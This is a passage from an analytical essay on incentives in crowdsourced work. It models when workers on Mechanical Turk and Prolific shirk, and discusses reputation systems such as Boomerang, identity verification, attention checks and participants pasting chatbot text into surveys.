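With rates like that, a worker has little reason to be careful. If requesters rejected 3% of careless work and 1% of good work, q − r would be only 0.02. A rejection would then have to cost the worker 100 before she preferred to do the job properly. She would lose the price of 5, so the damage to her reputation would have to cost her another 95, about her profit on 32 jobs. Requesters couldn't learn much from her record either. After 100 tasks, about one in five careless workers would have at most one rejection, which is the average for honest workers.

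Gaikwad and colleagues designed Boomerang so that the ratings people give affect whom they are matched with later. Workers whom a requester has rated highly get first access to his next tasks, so if he praises a careless worker, he is likely to get her again. Workers' ratings of requesters likewise determine which tasks appear at the top of the workers' own lists.

In one experiment, 35 experienced requesters rated workers on three tasks. Each then privately chose the best of three workers ten times, with no consequences attached. Ordinary ratings predicted 3.9 of the ten choices, barely more than the 3.3 expected by chance, while Boomerang ratings predicted 4.6. Requesters using Boomerang also gave far fewer top ratings, an average of 8.7 out of 21 instead of 15.2. In a parallel experiment with 42 workers rating requesters, Boomerang raised the number of choices predicted from 4.5 to 5.6.

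A further experiment tested a feature that tells workers how often a requester rejects people with ratings like theirs. Twelve requesters decided whether to accept answers to 24 small tasks. Those who knew workers would see their rejection rates made the right decision 78% of the time, compared with 66% for the others. Assuming that wrongful approvals and wrongful rejections were equally common, q − r rises from 0.32 to 0.56. At a price of 5, the expected penalty for shirking rises from 1.6 to 2.8, which exceeds the worker's effort cost of 2.

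Twelve people is a very small sample, though. The workers had also finished before the requesters judged them, so the experiment couldn't show whether better judgement leads to more effort. And Boomerang doesn't motivate a requester who will post only one task.

### Keeping the same identity

Ho and colleagues worried that a worker could shed a bad record by using a new email address. That is harder now. Prolific says it makes new participants verify their ID and phone number, and later gives them unannounced video checks. It suspends anyone who fails, and anyone who misses the deadline has to repeat the 50 entry checks. Rejections also reduce a participant's access to later studies, so R is above zero.

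Mechanical Turk's closure made its records worthless. Workers could submit tasks until September 30, but requesters had until October 30 to approve or reject them. Because no more tasks would be posted, a worker whose work was rejected during that month could lose her pay but not future work on the site, and workers could no longer punish a requester who rejected good work by avoiding his tasks. The one remaining safeguard was automatic approval, which meant a requester had to actively reject work to avoid paying for it.

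### Careless answers and chatbot answers

Estimates of how much online work is worthless vary widely. Justin Sulik, a researcher quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, estimates that 5% to 10% of the data is junk, depending on the platform. He thinks one claim, that bots produced 97% of responses, is unrealistic. In the running example, a requester who pays in advance breaks even if half of the workers deliver, so the requester would still profit with 10% junk. But Sulik's figure comes from sites where researchers can refuse to pay, and the share might be much higher if they couldn't.

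Kay (2025) describes using pairs of opposite statements to detect carelessness. Someone who agrees that they talk a lot should disagree that they rarely talk. If the answers to such pairs are uncorrelated across a large sample, many people aren't reading the questions.

Simpler checks can miss most bogus respondents. In an older analysis by the Pew Research Center, 76% of bogus respondents passed both an attention check and a speed check. Among respondents from a crowdsourcing site, the two checks removed only 7% of the bogus cases. With q at 0.07 and a price of 5, a shirker with no reputation to protect has an expected loss of only 0.35.

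In one recent test on Prolific, 45% of participants appeared to paste chatbot text into an open-ended answer, according to *Nearly half of online survey responses may come from AI, study finds*, which reports research by Anne-Marie Nussberger and others at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. The headline overstates the result, because the figure comes from a single test using a type of question that makes pasting especially tempting, and participants who pasted that answer may have done the rest of the survey themselves.

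Chatbots change the worker's choice because they let her produce something that looks like work with little effort. If using a chatbot takes 0.2 units of effort and doing the task herself takes 2, she does it herself only if (q − r)(p + R) is at least 2 − 0.2 = 1.8. Shirking saves her almost as much effort as before, but q may have fallen sharply, because a check that caught 90% of people typing at random might catch very few who paste in a fluent paragraph.

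Prolific advertises a detector with 98.7% precision, meaning that 98.7% of the answers it flags are from chatbots. Precision doesn't measure how many chatbot answers the detector misses. If 450 of 1,000 answers came from chatbots and the detector flagged 100, about 99 of those flags would be right, but 351 chatbot answers would get through. Then q is about 0.22 and r is close to zero, so the worker needs at least 8.3 at stake. The price accounts for 5 of that, so her reputation has to be worth at least another 3.3.

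Prolific is cautious about acting on evidence of AI use. Prolific's *What to do with flagged responses* tells researchers not to reject an answer on suspicion of AI use alone, because an honest participant who is falsely accused loses pay and standing. It advises them to pay for the answer but leave it out of their analysis. A flag from the company's own detector can lead to rejection, but Prolific's *What are authenticity checks?* treats it as a signal for the researcher to review, and the worker can dispute the result. This caution protects honest workers, but it also means that more people who used a chatbot get paid.

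Mechanical Turk's agreement banned automated substitutes for a worker's own judgement however good they were, but the harm from using one depends on what the requester wanted. If he needs a caption for a photograph and the chatbot's is as good as the worker's, he gets something worth 10 at a cost to her of 0.2. The total surplus is 9.8, compared with 8 from honest effort, and there is no welfare loss as long as the chatbot's answer is worth at least 8.2 to him. He may still resent paying 5 for it when he could have asked the chatbot himself. If he wants to know what people think, the chatbot's answer is worth nothing to him, and the loss is 8.2 compared with an honest answer. The loss is larger if he can't tell which answers are fake and they spoil the rest of his data.
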